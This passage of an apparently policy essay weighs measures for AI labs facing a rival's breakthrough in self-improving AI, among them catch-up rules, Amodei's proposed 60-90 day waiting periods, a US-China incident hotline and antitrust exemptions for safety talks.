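A proportionate response is large enough to protect the members from a rival that has advanced, but no larger than the evidence justifies. With the invented numbers above, one report might justify more inspections and preparing to speed up, and two might justify speeding up. OpenAI's policy on careless rivals follows this idea by letting the company lower its safeguards only after checking the facts and only by a limited amount.

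Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy that would work well as a rule for members of an agreement. The laboratory that is behind always races, while the leader waits until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the laboratories are level, both slow down again. In their model, the danger depends only on the most capable laboratory, so a follower adds none by catching up. A rule like this would give members a right to catch up with a rival but not to overtake it, so a laboratory worried about falling behind would have less reason to leave the agreement.

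If the news is true, this rule works only when the leader agrees to wait. A leader that refuses and keeps improving its own AI would pull further ahead, and followers could then use their right to catch up to keep racing indefinitely. The model also assumes that followers can catch up safely. A follower in a hurry might copy a dangerous ability without the leader's safeguards, or misjudge how advanced the leader's AI is and overtake it.

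Gan finds that each laboratory has a stronger reason to race when there are more laboratories. An agreement among three companies would therefore come under strain if a fourth reached the frontier, even if nobody cheated. Members could offer the newcomer the same terms, but some companies might then try to reach the frontier to get an invitation.

### Waiting periods

Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI. UA.News reports that he compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He gave no figures for the levels of ability at which regulators could block a model with inadequate safeguards, leaving an agency to set them.

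A waiting period helps with false alarms because it applies to everyone all the time, so nobody has to prove that a rival has crossed a line before the wait begins. It also gives investigators time to produce a second report. Ninety days would have been long enough for METR to do its work at Anthropic and publish its report, but 60 days would not.

Anthropic's trial version is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days if none overlapped with other work, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

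Even the longer wait may slow a company less than these totals suggest, because the company could keep using its previous model for research. Anthropic finished three strong models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers one or two models behind the newest, which would slow them down but not stop them. A company could also make many small improvements so that no single model qualified as much more capable than the last. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research, an objection Tech Trenches raised to the 14-day trial.

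Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and propose a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would avoid having to decide how long to wait, but it would need the same measurements and inspections. A false report that someone had broken it would also be even more alarming.

If the news is true and the rival is an American company, the wait applies to the model that caused the alarm and gives everyone else two or three months to react. If the rival is abroad, an American law would slow its American competitors but not the rival itself. Congress could let the agency shorten the wait in that case, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress.

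### Emergency channels between the United States and China

The new channel between the United States and China, which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents, has a Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow opened a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviets could see American aircraft flying towards the fighting but couldn't tell why, so President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell them that the aircraft were going to help a damaged American ship.

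An AI channel could similarly let officials ask the other side about something alarming, such as a new data centre or a cyberattack by runaway agents, before they responded. But a channel for accidents does not automatically cover reports of progress, and neither government has a reason to reveal how far its companies have got. The other side may also not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

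If a Chinese company had built self-improving AI, Chinese officials could deny it, and without inspections the United States would have little reason to believe them. The channel might still be useful for explaining the United States' planned response, so that China didn't mistake a limited step for an all-out race.

### Legal permission for rivals to talk

American antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to hold back, as Green and Porter's cartels do. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies had done little more than support the same idea in public. Their lawyers would presumably advise against a private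 call to ask whether a rumour about a rival was true.

Congress could protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they discuss safety and the pace of development, preferably with officials present. The Defense Production Act is a precedent, since it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against such claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

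The main objection is that companies could use the permission to protect their profits. Anthropic's critics already accuse it of "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company writes the rules to suit itself. Laboratories allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could easily go on to discuss prices, or set safety standards that a smaller competitor can't afford. Keeping the permission narrow and publishing minutes of the meetings would reduce this danger, although minutes about a rival's breakthrough might reveal how to repeat it.

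If the news is true, the other laboratories can agree on a limited response within days, provided they have permission to talk to each other. Without that permission, each has to guess what the others will do, and a laboratory that expects the others to race will probably race too.
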